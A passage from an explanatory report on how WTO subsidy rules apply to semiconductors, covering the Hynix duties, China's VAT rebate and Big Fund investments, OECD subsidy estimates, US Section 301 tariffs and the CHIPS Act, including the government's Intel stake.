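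China's claims also cover the provision on private bodies that a government entrusts or directs, which was at issue in the Hynix cases. Australia, a third party in the dispute, cites the WTO ruling on the EU's Hynix duty in DFAT's *Australia's Executive Summary* (2026). The US has concentrated on state-owned entities, arguing in USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2026) that China's definition of a public body relies on mistaken Appellate Body rulings. If the panel agreed with the US, investigators could count lending by many state-owned banks as the government's own and would have less need to prove that the government directed it.

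The WTO set up the panel in April 2025, but its members were not in place until October. Both sides then asked for much more time to prepare their submissions, and in April 2026 the chair said the final report would not be ready before the second quarter of 2027. About half of the duties' five-year term will have passed by then. Because China and the EU have agreed to settle any appeal by arbitration, neither can block the result by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body.

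### How well the duty suits chips

Cars are imported as finished products whose maker and country of origin customs officers can identify, while most chips are imported inside other products. The Hynix duties could work because computer makers buy DRAM as a separate part. The European measure covered chips, processed wafers (those with the memory circuits already on them) and standard memory modules from Korea, but not computers containing them. It also did not cover chips made elsewhere, and Hynix also had a plant in the US. In one review, the US Department of Commerce had to address an allegation that Hynix was circumventing the American duty.

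The gap can hurt the importing country's own manufacturers. Suppose a computer contains $60 of memory and the duty is 44 percent. A domestic factory pays $26.40 more for each computer it assembles with imported Hynix chips. A factory abroad can put the same chips into the same computer and export it to that country without paying the duty. Over time, the duty encourages companies to assemble computers abroad, and domestic memory makers lose customers.

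Investigators could try to impose a duty on the computers instead, but they would have to show that the chip subsidy had reached the computer maker. American rules attribute a subsidy for a component to the finished product when the same company or companies under common control make both. If an independent computer maker buys the chips at a market price, the benefit may well stay with the chipmaker. In the Hynix review, the Council faced a comparable problem with loans that Korean banks had made to a Chinese company's new subsidiary to buy Hynix's display business. The Council refused to count the loans as a subsidy to Hynix, partly because nothing showed that the benefit had passed through to Hynix.

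Duties also take time to impose, and they generally do not apply to past imports. If an importing country needs two years to notice the $1 billion grant in the earlier example, investigate it and impose a duty, about $504 million of the $1.15 billion in benefits will belong to years that have already passed. The duty applies only to chips sold to that country, so if it buys a tenth of the company's output, it will collect at most about $64 million over the remaining three years, even if the rate follows the American schedule exactly. Several large markets acting together could collect more, as happened with Hynix. But a duty requires proof of injury to a domestic industry, so a country that imports all its advanced processors cannot use this remedy.

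A duty also leaves the subsidised company in business. Hynix survived, repaid its restructured debts and was the world's second-largest memory chipmaker by the time Japan lifted the last duty. It is unclear how much the duties and the WTO rulings changed the trade. *Firm's Responsive Behaviours in WTO Trade Disputes*, a study of the three Hynix disputes using product and company data, notes that recent research has found no clear causal link between settling a dispute and later changes in trade.

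Countervailing duties are weakest against a chipmaker that sells mainly in its own country. The only WTO remedy for foreign suppliers that lose customers there is a serious-prejudice case. This matters most in China, which buys large numbers of foreign chips and subsidises companies to replace them.

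## China's chip tax rebate of 2004 and its state chip funds

In 2004 the US complained to the WTO about a Chinese tax that favoured domestic chipmakers, and China agreed to change it within four months. China now supports its chipmakers largely through state investment funds, which handle far more money and are much harder to challenge.

### The tax rebate

In the early 2000s, China charged a 17 percent value-added tax on chips but refunded part of it to companies that made chips in China. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade magazine, reported that importers paid up to five times as much tax as local manufacturers. On that basis, the tax on a $10 chip was $1.70 if it was imported and as little as 34 cents if it was made in China.

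The US requested consultations on 18 March 2004 (DS309), in the first WTO case against China, which had joined in December 2001. USTR's *WTO Dispute Settlement Proceeding Regarding China-Value-Added Tax on Integrated Circuits* (2004) sets out the complaint. The main claim was under GATT Article III, which forbids a member to tax imported goods more heavily than like domestic goods, and the complaint did not rely on the SCM Agreement. China also gave refunds on chips that Chinese companies had designed but had to manufacture abroad because China lacked the technology. The US argued that these refunds favoured imports from some members over imports from others, and that they discriminated against foreign chip designers in breach of the GATS, the WTO's agreement on services.

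A discriminatory tax is easy to challenge because the evidence is in the tax rules. The US could point to the 17 percent rate and to the Chinese documents that granted the refunds, the first of them dated June 2000. It did not have to show that the refunds conferred a benefit, that American companies had lost sales or that prices had fallen. China could not have defended the refunds as payments to domestic producers, which the GATT permits, because they reduced the tax on each chip and the Canadian magazines ruling had established that tax reductions do not count as such payments.

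The two governments settled in July 2004, so no panel ruled on the rebates. China immediately stopped certifying new products and manufacturers for rebates, and agreed to end payments to existing recipients by 1 April 2005. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* records that China carried out the settlement by abolishing the rebates.

### From tax breaks to investment funds

The settlement left China free to help its chipmakers in other ways. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, received a five-year tax holiday followed by five years at half the normal rate, according to *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), a report by ITIF, an American think tank that is very critical of Chinese policy. SMIC also got tariff exemptions and loans from state-owned banks. A tax holiday on profits puts no extra tax on imported chips, so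 the argument from DS309 does not apply. At most, the holiday is an actionable subsidy, and another government would have to prove adverse effects to challenge it.

Chinese plans had produced few strong chipmakers by then. In the 1990s the government gave 2 billion yuan to one company, Huajing, for a venture with the American firm Lucent. The project took eight years, and its chips were out of date when they reached the market. Chip imports grew from $41 billion in 2002 to $279 billion in 2014, although China re-exported about half of these chips inside phones, computers and other products.

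In 2014 the government issued guidelines that called for an entire chip industry within China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American industry's trade body, describes them as a sharp acceleration of earlier efforts. VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019) judged the plans that followed to be the best funded so far and the most likely to succeed. Their main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, which has had three rounds and buys shares in chip companies and their plants.

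| Round | Size | Investors include |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About $23 billion | Ministry of Finance, China Tobacco, China Mobile, a Beijing city investment company |
| October 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan ($28.9 billion) | China Development Bank, the state tobacco monopoly |
| May 2024 | About $47.5 billion | Ministry of Finance, large state-owned banks |

The figure for the first round comes from TechNode (2019), a news site covering Chinese technology, and the figure for the third comes from Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. The $150 billion that some accounts give for the first round was the target for the whole 2014 plan, including money from provinces, cities and state-owned companies. Tom's Hardware also reports an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that China spent about $142 billion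 on chip policy from 2014 to 2023.

By 2018 the first fund owned 19 percent of SMIC. Including the stakes of two other state-backed companies, the state held 45 percent, up from 15 percent in 2014. The fund also held 10 percent of Hua Hong Semiconductor and 29 percent of a Hua Hong plant in Wuxi, and put $1.8 billion into Shanghai Huali, a plant that was 95 percent state-owned. In 2015 it helped the packaging company JCET buy a Singaporean rival.

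Cities and provinces also invest in chipmakers. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuxi set up chip funds, and an investment company owned by the city of Hefei put $8 billion into the DRAM maker ChangXin Memory Technologies. Yangtze Memory Technologies, which makes storage chips, started with $24 billion in government funding for its first Wuhan factory. These local efforts often compete with one another. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, finds that cities keep weak companies expanding, which lowers prices in China and abroad. It also finds that chip buyers benefit from the cheaper supply, and that manufacturers learn to cut costs as they produce more.

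### Is a chip fund a public body?

A complaint against these investments would have to show that the money came from the government. ITIF claims that China uses state-owned companies as investors to make its subsidies look like private investment. The evidence for that motive is thin, but investing through state-owned companies still creates a legal problem for the complainant.

The governmental-authority test comes from DS379, the 2011 case about American duties on Chinese pipes, tyres and woven sacks. US investigators had found that state-owned companies supplied the manufacturers with cheap steel and rubber, and had treated the suppliers as public bodies mainly because the state owned most of their shares. The panel accepted this approach, reasoning that a public body is any entity the government controls. The Appellate Body disagreed and held that a public body must possess, exercise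 or be vested with governmental authority. A law that gives an entity such authority is the clearest proof, but a sustained practice of carrying out government functions can also be enough. Government control counts as evidence if it is meaningful and the government uses it to direct the entity's conduct.

The same ruling went against China on state-owned banks. The US investigators had evidence beyond who owned the banks, including a Chinese law that required banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy. The Appellate Body therefore upheld their finding that the banks were public bodies.

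The US objects that the test lets governments subsidise through companies they own. It argues that if a government can use a company's money as its own, rivals suffer the same harm whether or not the company has official powers. The test also requires evidence about how a foreign state directs its companies, which outsiders can rarely get. China answers that a state-owned company acting commercially is not the government, and that a test based on ownership alone would cast suspicion on ordinary sales and loans. The American test would remove a stage at which many complaints could fail, but investigators would still have to prove benefit and specificity, so not all of those transactions would count as subsidies.

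The national fund itself would probably meet the Appellate Body's test. The Ministry of Finance is a major investor, and the fund exists to carry out a plan of the State Council, China's cabinet. The bank ruling suggests that an entity can behave like a business and still perform a government function, which would weaken any defence that the fund is a company whose professional managers seek profitable investments.

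Other investors would be harder to classify. A chart in *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) shows that the direct and indirect owners of a single SMIC plant in Beijing include the national fund, a Beijing city fund and several holding companies. A complainant would have to establish the status of each investor whose money it wanted to count. For any investor that was not a public body, it would also have to prove that the government had entrusted or directed the investment, as in the Hynix cases. *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (Matsumoto, Papazian and Sauvage, 2024) shows that the problem extends beyond funds, because state enterprises also provide other companies with cheap loans and inputs.

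### What would a private investor have done?

Money from a public body is a subsidy only if it confers a benefit. A grant nearly always does, but a fund receives shares in return for its money, so the test under Article 14(a) of the SCM Agreement is whether its decision to invest is consistent with the usual practice of private investors "in the territory of that Member".

If the company is listed on a stock exchange, investigators can start with the share price. If a state fund pays $12 each for 100 million new shares that trade at $10, the company receives $200 million more than the market would have paid. An unlisted company has no such price, and according to the OECD's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023), the benefit could be anything from zero to the whole investment. The amount depends on whether a private investor would have bought the shares at all, what return they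 could have expected and how long they would have waited for it.

The last question is especially difficult to answer for chip plants. A new memory maker can lose money for years while it learns to produce working chips cheaply, and a patient private investor might accept those losses in the hope of large profits later. But TechNode quotes an industry consultant who thought that new Chinese memory makers might have to sell at a loss to win customers, and that government money could keep them going. Either a bold investment or a subsidy could therefore lead to losses, so later losses do not prove that the original decision was uncommercial.

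The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures something broader. It also counts support when a government keeps its money in a company whose returns stay below what private shareholders would demand. To estimate the required return, it uses both the average for the industry and a standard formula from finance, the capital asset pricing model:

required return = safe rate + β × (market return − safe rate)

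Here β measures how strongly the company's shares move with the whole stock market. Suppose the safe rate is 3 percent, the market returns 9 percent and β is 1.3. Investors would require a return of 3 + 1.3 × (9 − 3), or 10.8 percent. If a state fund has $2 billion in a chipmaker that returns 4 percent, the shortfall is 6.8 percent, or $136 million a year. If the benchmark is instead an industry average return of 9 percent, the shortfall is $100 million a year. Neither figure would settle a WTO case, because the test under the SCM Agreement applies to the decision to invest, while the OECD's method measures the returns afterwards.

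Limiting the comparison to investors in the same country also leaves few private decisions to compare with the fund's if state money dominates that country's chip industry. Private investors may also buy shares in a chipmaker because they expect the state to rescue it. Their purchases would then make the fund's decision look commercial, even though these investors were relying on government support.

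### The OECD's measurements

In 2019 the OECD published a study of 21 chip companies that together earned about two-thirds of the industry's revenue in 2018. Because governments disclose so little about subsidies, the OECD's researchers worked from the companies' accounts and other public records. They added up grants, tax concessions, cheap loans and, for companies with state shareholders, the benefit from government equity.

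The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* puts total support for 21 chip companies at more than $50 billion from 2014 to 2018. About a third went to three companies outside mainland China: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. Aid for research and investment, which all 21 companies received, made up more than two-thirds of the total.

China stood out for how much support its chip companies received relative to their size, and for its use of cheap loans and equity. SMIC received support worth over 40 percent of its revenue, according to TechNode. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group controlled by a state university, received $3.14 billion through cheap loans, SMIC $695 million and JCET $688 million. Among companies outside China, SK Hynix received the most through such loans, at $34 million. China accounted for 98 percent of the support through cheap loans and 86 percent of the support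 through equity.

The equity estimate is the least certain. The OECD put the benefit at between $5 billion and $15 billion for six companies, four of them Chinese. ITIF cites another OECD figure, about $22 billion in equity that government funds had committed to the four Chinese companies. That is the full investment, whereas a subsidy calculation would count only the part that private investors would not have provided on the same terms. The Chinese companies' weak profits suggest that this part was substantial. They doubled their assets between 2014 and 2018, but their average profit margin in 2018 was a fifth of their foreign rivals'.

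On 1 June 2026, the OECD published a much larger successor, the *OECD MAGIC Database of Industrial Subsidies*, which covers 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. Subsidies to chip companies averaged just over 2 percent of revenue worldwide, but for companies based in China they reached nearly 10 percent in 2021 and 2022. These figures leave out government equity, one of the main forms of support for companies in which the Big Fund invests. The OECD is still working to add it.

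The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that subsidies have grown considerably relative to chipmakers' revenue in most of the regions it covers since at least 2020. Chinese companies still receive the most by that measure.

Official disclosure has worsened. In 2025, 117 WTO members, or 70 percent, notified no subsidies, up from 26 members in 1995. Many Chinese companies used to publish detailed lists of their grants but now report a single total. A government preparing a complaint would therefore find it harder to collect evidence than the OECD did in 2019.

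### China's defence

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the OECD's 2026 report three days after it appeared. According to MLex's *China rejects OECD findings on industrial subsidies* (2026), the ministry said that OECD members also use subsidies, that China's subsidies comply with WTO rules, and that the OECD had used imprecise definitions and a biased sample.

The point about definitions is partly right. The OECD acknowledges that it takes a broader view of support than some definitions of a subsidy do, so its totals do not show how much money breaks WTO rules. All four Chinese companies in its earlier study, from 2019, also had state shareholders. The sample left out HiSilicon, the privately held chip designer owned by Huawei, which TechNode reported was the only Chinese chip company among the world's 20 largest. The study is therefore good evidence about China's state-backed manufacturers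 but weaker evidence about the country's chip industry as a whole.

Some independent research supports China on the scale of its spending. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, find that China is not an outlier once they account for the size of its market. According to ITIF, China accounted for $212.2 billion of chip sales in 2019 and North America for $59.5 billion, a ratio of about 3.6. The $142 billion estimate of Chinese spending is also about 3.6 times the $39 billion that the US committed over the same decade, so support in the two countries looks similar relative to the size of the local market.

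That comparison favors China in one respect, because many of the chips sold there are re-exported in electronics. It is also of little use to a company competing with SMIC. If a rival's subsidy equals 40 percent of its revenue, the rival can charge much less, however large its home market is. Countervailing duties also depend on the company's sales, not the country's chip consumption.

Critics and defenders also disagree about the effect on innovation. ITIF quotes an example by technology policy analyst James Lewis in which ten companies share a market equally and subsidies create two more. Each company's share falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent, and the original ten have less to spend on research. Lewis assumes that the newcomers cannot yet do research of the same quality. If they can, total research may not fall. Goldberg and colleagues find that what one chipmaker learns in production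 spreads to companies in other countries, partly through shared customers and suppliers. Some of the gains from a Chinese subsidy could therefore go to foreign companies, although governments and companies can restrict the spread of knowledge.

### Proposals for stricter rules

On 14 January 2020, the trade ministers of the US, the EU and Japan published detailed proposals to change the SCM Agreement. They would add four kinds of subsidy to the outright ban:

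- unlimited government guarantees;
- support for a failing company without a credible restructuring plan;
- support for a company in an industry with too much capacity, if it cannot get long-term finance from independent commercial sources;
- certain forms of direct debt forgiveness.

The reversed burden of proof would cover, among others, excessively large subsidies and those that create massive manufacturing capacity without private commercial participation. It could well cover the $24 billion of government funding for Yangtze Memory's first factory, in which case China would have to show that the subsidy had done no serious harm.

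The ministers also rejected the DS379 test, saying that an entity can be a public body without governmental authority, but they did not agree on a new definition. Another proposal would ban any subsidy that a government failed to notify and another member reported, unless the government supplied the missing information by a deadline. Governments now have little reason to disclose their subsidies, and the proposal would give them one.

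These changes need the agreement of the WTO's members, including China, and three of China's rivals designed them largely with China in mind. The proposals also do not define "excessively large", and all three sponsors have since promised billions for chip plants at home.

### American tariffs on older chips

The US has meanwhile acted under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which allows USTR to impose tariffs over foreign practices it considers unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. In December 2024, USTR opened an investigation into China's production of "legacy" chips, older designs that are unsuitable for training advanced AI models but are used in large numbers in cars, medical devices and weapons. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* notes that the investigation also covered chips inside finished products and the wafers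 used to make the chips.

A year later USTR found that China had targeted the industry for dominance, and that this was unreasonable and burdened American commerce. USTR cited lost business and investment for American chipmakers and the risks of depending on Chinese supply (EY, 2025). Neither finding required the proof that a WTO complaint about an actionable subsidy would need.

The resulting tariff began at zero. It rises on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). It comes on top of a 50 percent tariff from an earlier Section 301 investigation. EY thought the delay was meant to protect a one-year trade truce between the United States and China. Mondaq's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* says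 USTR can change the timetable.

The tariff has a weak legal basis at the WTO. In 2020 a panel ruled that American tariffs from the earlier investigation broke the GATT, and the US appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case. The tariff also applies only to 18 customs categories of chips and related materials, so, like a countervailing duty, it does not cover chips inside finished products.

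### Pressure to buy Chinese equipment

Foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines may lose sales in China. ITIF says one original purpose of the 2014 fund was to buy foreign equipment, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Companies seeking approval to build or expand a plant had to show that they would meet this requirement, which the government had not published.

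If a company must meet the quota to receive a state fund's investment, and the investment confers a benefit, it is a prohibited subsidy. If the quota is only a condition for permission to build, the ban on local-content subsidies does not apply, but the quota would still treat imported machines less favourably than Chinese ones, contrary to GATT Article III:4. China also promised when it joined the WTO not to make investment approval depend on local content.

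A case against this unwritten rule would be almost as simple legally as the one against the tax rebate, but harder to prove. In 2004 the US could cite published Chinese documents by number and date. WTO members can challenge an unwritten rule, as several did successfully against Argentina's import restrictions in 2015, but they must first show that it exists and what it requires. The best witnesses would be Chinese chipmakers and foreign equipment makers. Both may be reluctant to testify, because the chipmakers need official approval for their next plant and the equipment makers still hope to sell to them.

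## The US CHIPS Act under WTO rules

The US has complained about Chinese chip subsidies since 2004, but it now pays large subsidies itself under the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. No WTO member has brought a full case against the Act. A complainant could easily show that nearly all of the support is specific to the chip industry, but it would probably also have to prove commercial harm, which is harder while many of the plants are still years from producing chips.

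### What the Act pays for

The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). In response, Congress gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion to support factories and $11 billion for research, and created a tax credit for companies that invest in chip plants.

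By the end of January 2025, Commerce had made final awards to 19 companies. Seven of them account for about 95 percent of the money:

| Company | Award (up to) |
|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion, including $5 billion in loans |
| Intel | $7.9 billion |
| Micron | $6.4 billion, after an increase in June 2025 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion |
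| SK Hynix | $1.0 billion, including $500 million in loans |

Commerce normally pays in stages, as a company finishes a building, installs machines or reaches a set level of output. *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, says Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, or 42 percent of the direct funding awarded by then. Intel had received $7.9 billion of that. By mid-July, Commerce had committed $31.7 billion to 49 projects, and about a tenth of the available money was left. Applications for the last part of the programme, which supports suppliers of materials and equipment, closed on 1 November 2026.

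The tax credit may be worth more than the grants. It covered 25 percent of what a company spent on a plant that makes chips or chipmaking equipment until Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025. Total spending on the credit is not capped, and a company that owes too little tax to use all of it can take the rest in cash. Texas Instruments said in 2024, when the rate was still 25 percent, that it expected $6 billion to $8 billion from the credit, several times its grant of $1.6 billion. The credit covers only plants on which construction starts by the end of 2026, but companies that start in time can claim it later, as they complete their plants. Some of the projects with grants run until 2033.

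Commerce has changed how it funds research. It cancelled $7.8 billion of awards, most of it for Natcast, a non-profit that was going to run a national research centre, after concluding that its creation broke federal law. It has since given research money directly to companies, including $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials. In October 2026 it made final awards of up to $389 million to four companies for work on power chips and their materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, sees a wider shift from subsidising chip factories to supporting all the technology behind AI compute.

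Companies that accept an award also accept limits on their business in China. For ten years they may not expand an advanced chip plant there by more than 5 percent, or a plant for older chips by more than 10 percent. They may build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85 percent of its output goes into products used in China. If they break these rules, Commerce can demand the whole award back. The limits matter most to Samsung and SK Hynix, which both have large memory plants in China.

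### The government's shares in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of Intel's support into shares. The government took 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion came from a Pentagon programme for secure military chips. Intel kept the $2.2 billion it had already received. The government may buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's holding in its own manufacturing business falls below 51 percent.

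Intel seems to have had little choice. In *'Rejection will have consequences'*, Stan (2026) describes court documents about how Commerce pressed the company to accept. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Under the private-investor test, the conversion probably made the subsidy smaller. The government paid $20.47 a share for about 433 million new shares on a day when Intel's stock closed at $24.80. At that closing price, the shares were worth about $1.9 billion more than the government paid. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to pay $23 a share that same week. A complainant could argue that SoftBank already knew the government might invest, so its price was partly a bet on state support, but it would still be hard to show that the government overpaid.

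The deal also weakened the link between the money and any particular factory. Intel had promised to reach milestones at six projects, and Commerce dropped the milestones that Intel had not yet met. GAO reports that Commerce now treats the projects as complete because Intel has spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs, the full value of its award. Intel has delayed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030. A country challenging the Ohio plant would have to explain how the payment caused Intel to build it when Intel can keep the money without finishing the plant.

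Commerce has since asked for shares in several other deals. USA Rare Earth, which plans to mine and process metals in Texas, gave the government shares valued at $277 million in return for a grant of the same amount. It also gave warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price, valued at about $302 million, in connection with a $1.3 billion loan. In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven more companies, offering $874 million for minority stakes (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). The largest sum, up to $300 million, would go to GlobalFoundries. Stakes in the smaller companies may be harder to defend at the WTO than the Intel stake, because many of these companies have no comparable private investment that could be used to price the shares.

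### Applying the SCM Agreement

The first three steps of a complaint would be fairly easy for most of the Act's support.

| Support | Financial contribution | Benefit | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Direct transfer of money | The full amount | Yes |
| Loan | Direct transfer of money | The saving compared with a commercial loan | Yes |
| Tax credit | Revenue the government gives up | The full credit | Yes |
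| Share purchase | Direct transfer of money | Whatever a private investor would not have paid | Yes |

The tax credit is specific even though every qualifying company can claim it, because the law limits it to plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment. A panel would not need to examine which companies had used it.

The Act does not require companies to export. It requires them to build in the US, which WTO rules allow. A complainant would have a stronger case against a local-content condition. When Commerce invited applications in February 2023, it said it would consider, among many other factors, commitments to use American iron, steel and construction materials. This general preference probably falls short of a condition, but an award that contractually required a chipmaker to use American steel would be a prohibited subsidy. To comply, Commerce would only have to delete the clause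 and could keep paying the award.

The Act's limits on expansion in China also give a complainant little help. They restrict where a company may build but do not require it to choose American goods over imports. WTO rules on investment mainly cover conditions that affect trade in goods, and they give China no general right to receive a chip plant. Most of the Act's support is therefore at most actionable, and a complainant would have to prove adverse effects.

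### What the aircraft disputes took to prove

No WTO panel has yet ruled on serious prejudice from chip subsidies. The closest comparisons are the two disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing. Like advanced chips, large aircraft are made by a handful of companies that spend billions on a new product before selling it.

The American complaint was mainly about "launch aid", loans that European governments gave Airbus to develop new models. Airbus repaid them from sales, so it owed little if a model sold badly. The US had to show first that a commercial lender would have charged more, and then what Airbus would have done without the loans. For each model, the panel looked at what it had cost, how risky it was and what Airbus could have afforded. It concluded that Airbus could not have launched the same aircraft at the same times without them. On that basis, the US could count individual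 orders that Boeing had lost, such as easyJet's in 2002.

The European complaint succeeded on two arguments, one about technology and one about price. NASA and the Pentagon had paid for research that helped Boeing develop the 787, and the Appellate Body agreed that this had brought the aircraft to market earlier. As a result, Airbus lost orders and had to accept lower prices for its competing models. Some tax breaks also saved Boeing money on each aircraft it sold, so it could offer larger discounts. The Appellate Body found that Airbus lost two sales in 2005 because of these tax breaks, one to Japan Airlines and one to a leasing company in Singapore.

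| | Complaint about Airbus (DS316) | Complaint about Boeing (DS353) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for consultations | October 2004 | June 2005 |
| Panel report | June 2010 | March 2011 |
| Appellate Body report | May 2011 | March 2012 |
| Appeal ruling on compliance | May 2018 | March 2019 |
| Permission to retaliate | October 2019 | October 2020 |
| Yearly limit on retaliation | $7.5 billion | $4.0 billion |

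In the Airbus and Boeing disputes, both sides had to give the panels confidential records of bids, costs and discounts, and each panel took almost six years to report. The US waited fifteen years for the right to retaliate. It had used that right for less than eighteen months when it and the EU suspended their tariffs in 2021 for five years.

### Challenging a plant that has not opened

A factory grant helps a company build a plant but does not make each extra chip cheaper to produce, so it works more like launch aid than like a tax break on each aircraft. The complainant would therefore have to show that, without the grant, the company would have built the plant later, made it smaller or not built it at all.

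The evidence on this point is mixed. Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, nine months before the Act became law, and GlobalFoundries announced a second plant in New York in July 2021. The US could argue that both companies would have built anyway. But the Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of the subsidies in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the law. GlobalFoundries was also reportedly waiting for the Act before submitting construction plans.

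Official records could help a complainant too. Commerce assesses suppliers of materials and equipment partly on how much their projects need the money to be viable in the US. If a company won an award by showing that it needed the subsidy, a complainant could cite that record should the US later argue before a WTO panel that the subsidy made no difference.

The size of the subsidy also matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that awards should be worth 4 percent or less of a project. TSMC and Micron increased their planned investment during 2025, which brought their awards below that level. A 4 percent grant looks too small to decide whether a company builds, but the complainant could ask the panel to consider it together with the tax credit. Samsung's award was 12.8 percent of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas. If the whole investment qualified for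 the 35 percent credit, total support would reach almost 48 percent, or about $17.7 billion.

Much of the CHIPS Act money may only cover the higher cost of building in the US. If so, the chips need not be cheaper than chips from Taiwan, and a complainant would struggle to prove price undercutting. It could still argue that American production had replaced imports. But if TSMC moves some production from Taiwan to Arizona, TSMC keeps the sale. Taiwan could in principle complain that it had lost exports, but it would be challenging subsidies to its own largest company.

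A complainant can sometimes show lost sales before the first delivery. Boeing's 787 did not enter service until 2011, but orders that Airbus lost years earlier counted as lost sales. Contract chipmakers such as TSMC also win customers before a plant opens, because designers must adapt their chips to a particular manufacturing process. Losing such a contract could be evidence. Memory chips are largely interchangeable, so there may be no lost sales to count until a memory plant is running. Micron has delayed the opening of its first New York plant from 2028 to 2030.

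Market conditions in 2026 make a case even harder to prove. The value of worldwide chip sales in March was 79 percent higher than a year earlier, and memory chips are scarce. A company that can sell everything it makes has lost few sales to a subsidised rival. It could argue that its prices would have risen even faster without the subsidies, but that would be very hard to prove. The case would become stronger if demand fell as the new plants opened. Even then, at the pace of the aircraft disputes, a complaint filed in early 2027 would not produce a panel report until late 2032.

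### China's investigations into American chips

China objected to the Act as soon as it passed, calling parts of it discriminatory and warning that it would distort supply chains. In January 2025 the Chinese government said it would investigate claims that the US was unfairly subsidising its chipmakers and dumping older types of chip in China (Fortune, 2025).

The formal case that followed in September 2025 concerned only dumping, not subsidies. It covered certain analog chips, which handle signals such as sound, temperature and voltage. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce opened consultation on anti-dumping investigation* specifies interface chips and gate drivers made with 40-nanometre or older technology. Texas Instruments is one of the main American suppliers. At the same time, China opened a second investigation into whether American export controls and investment bans discriminated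 against Chinese chip companies.

According to the Chinese figures in Tech Edition's *China launches anti-dumping probe into US analogue chip suppliers*, imports of these chips from the US rose by 37 percent between 2022 and 2024 while their average price fell by 52 percent. American companies were therefore selling more chips but earning about a third less from them. That fits a price war but does not prove dumping, because investigators must compare prices in China with prices in the US. Tom's Hardware's *China launches anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* notes that Texas Instruments cut its prices in 2023 to defend its position in China, when oversupply was pushing down prices across the market.

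The CHIPS Act grants cannot explain the fall in prices, because Texas Instruments did not receive its final award until 20 December 2024. The tax credit was already available, but it was much too small to cut prices in half. In a later subsidy investigation, the grant would probably lead to only a modest duty. If Texas Instruments received the whole $1.6 billion at once, and the grant were spread over five years at a discount rate of 8 percent using the American method, the first-year benefit would be about $417 million, or 2.7 percent of the company's 2024 sales of $15.6 billion. The tax credit could add several percentage points to that rate.

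China had until 13 September 2026 to finish the dumping case, with a possible six-month extension. But on 1 November 2025 the White House announced a trade truce. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to end its investigations into American chip companies, including the dumping case. By this account, the two governments settled the case as part of a larger bargain, without a ruling on the evidence.

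China opened two more such investigations in March 2026, after the truce, one into American practices that it says disrupt global supply chains and one into barriers to trade in green products. Xinhua's *商务部：延长对美国相关做法措施贸易壁垒调查期限* (2026) reports that China has extended both until 27 December 2026, in an announcement that does not mention chips.

### Why no member has brought a full case

The WTO's appeals court no longer functions, so the US can block any ruling against it by appealing. This gives governments less reason to sue the US, but in 2024 China still challenged the clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, and it largely won before a panel.

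Fear of a counter-complaint did not stop China in that case either, although it heavily subsidises its own clean-technology companies. The main difference seems to be that the clean-energy complaint challenged local-content conditions, which WTO rules ban even without proof of harm, while a complaint about the CHIPS Act would require years of evidence about prices, plants and lost orders. It would also invite questions about the Chinese state's investments in SMIC and the country's memory makers. The effects of those investments would be easier to measure because the companies have been selling chips for years.

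Other governments have a more direct reason not to challenge the Act. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix won almost half the support that Commerce had awarded by January 2025. If Taiwan or South Korea won a case, the US might have to withdraw money from their own companies. The EU and Japan also subsidize new chip plants, including some owned by TSMC or its joint ventures, and would not want a ruling that made those subsidies easier to challenge.

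The best explanation is therefore that China held back because its legal case is weak, and that the American allies held back because they share interests with the United States. The lack of a working appeals process makes both problems worse, but it does not explain why China chose to challenge one American law and not the other.

### Tariffs beside the subsidies

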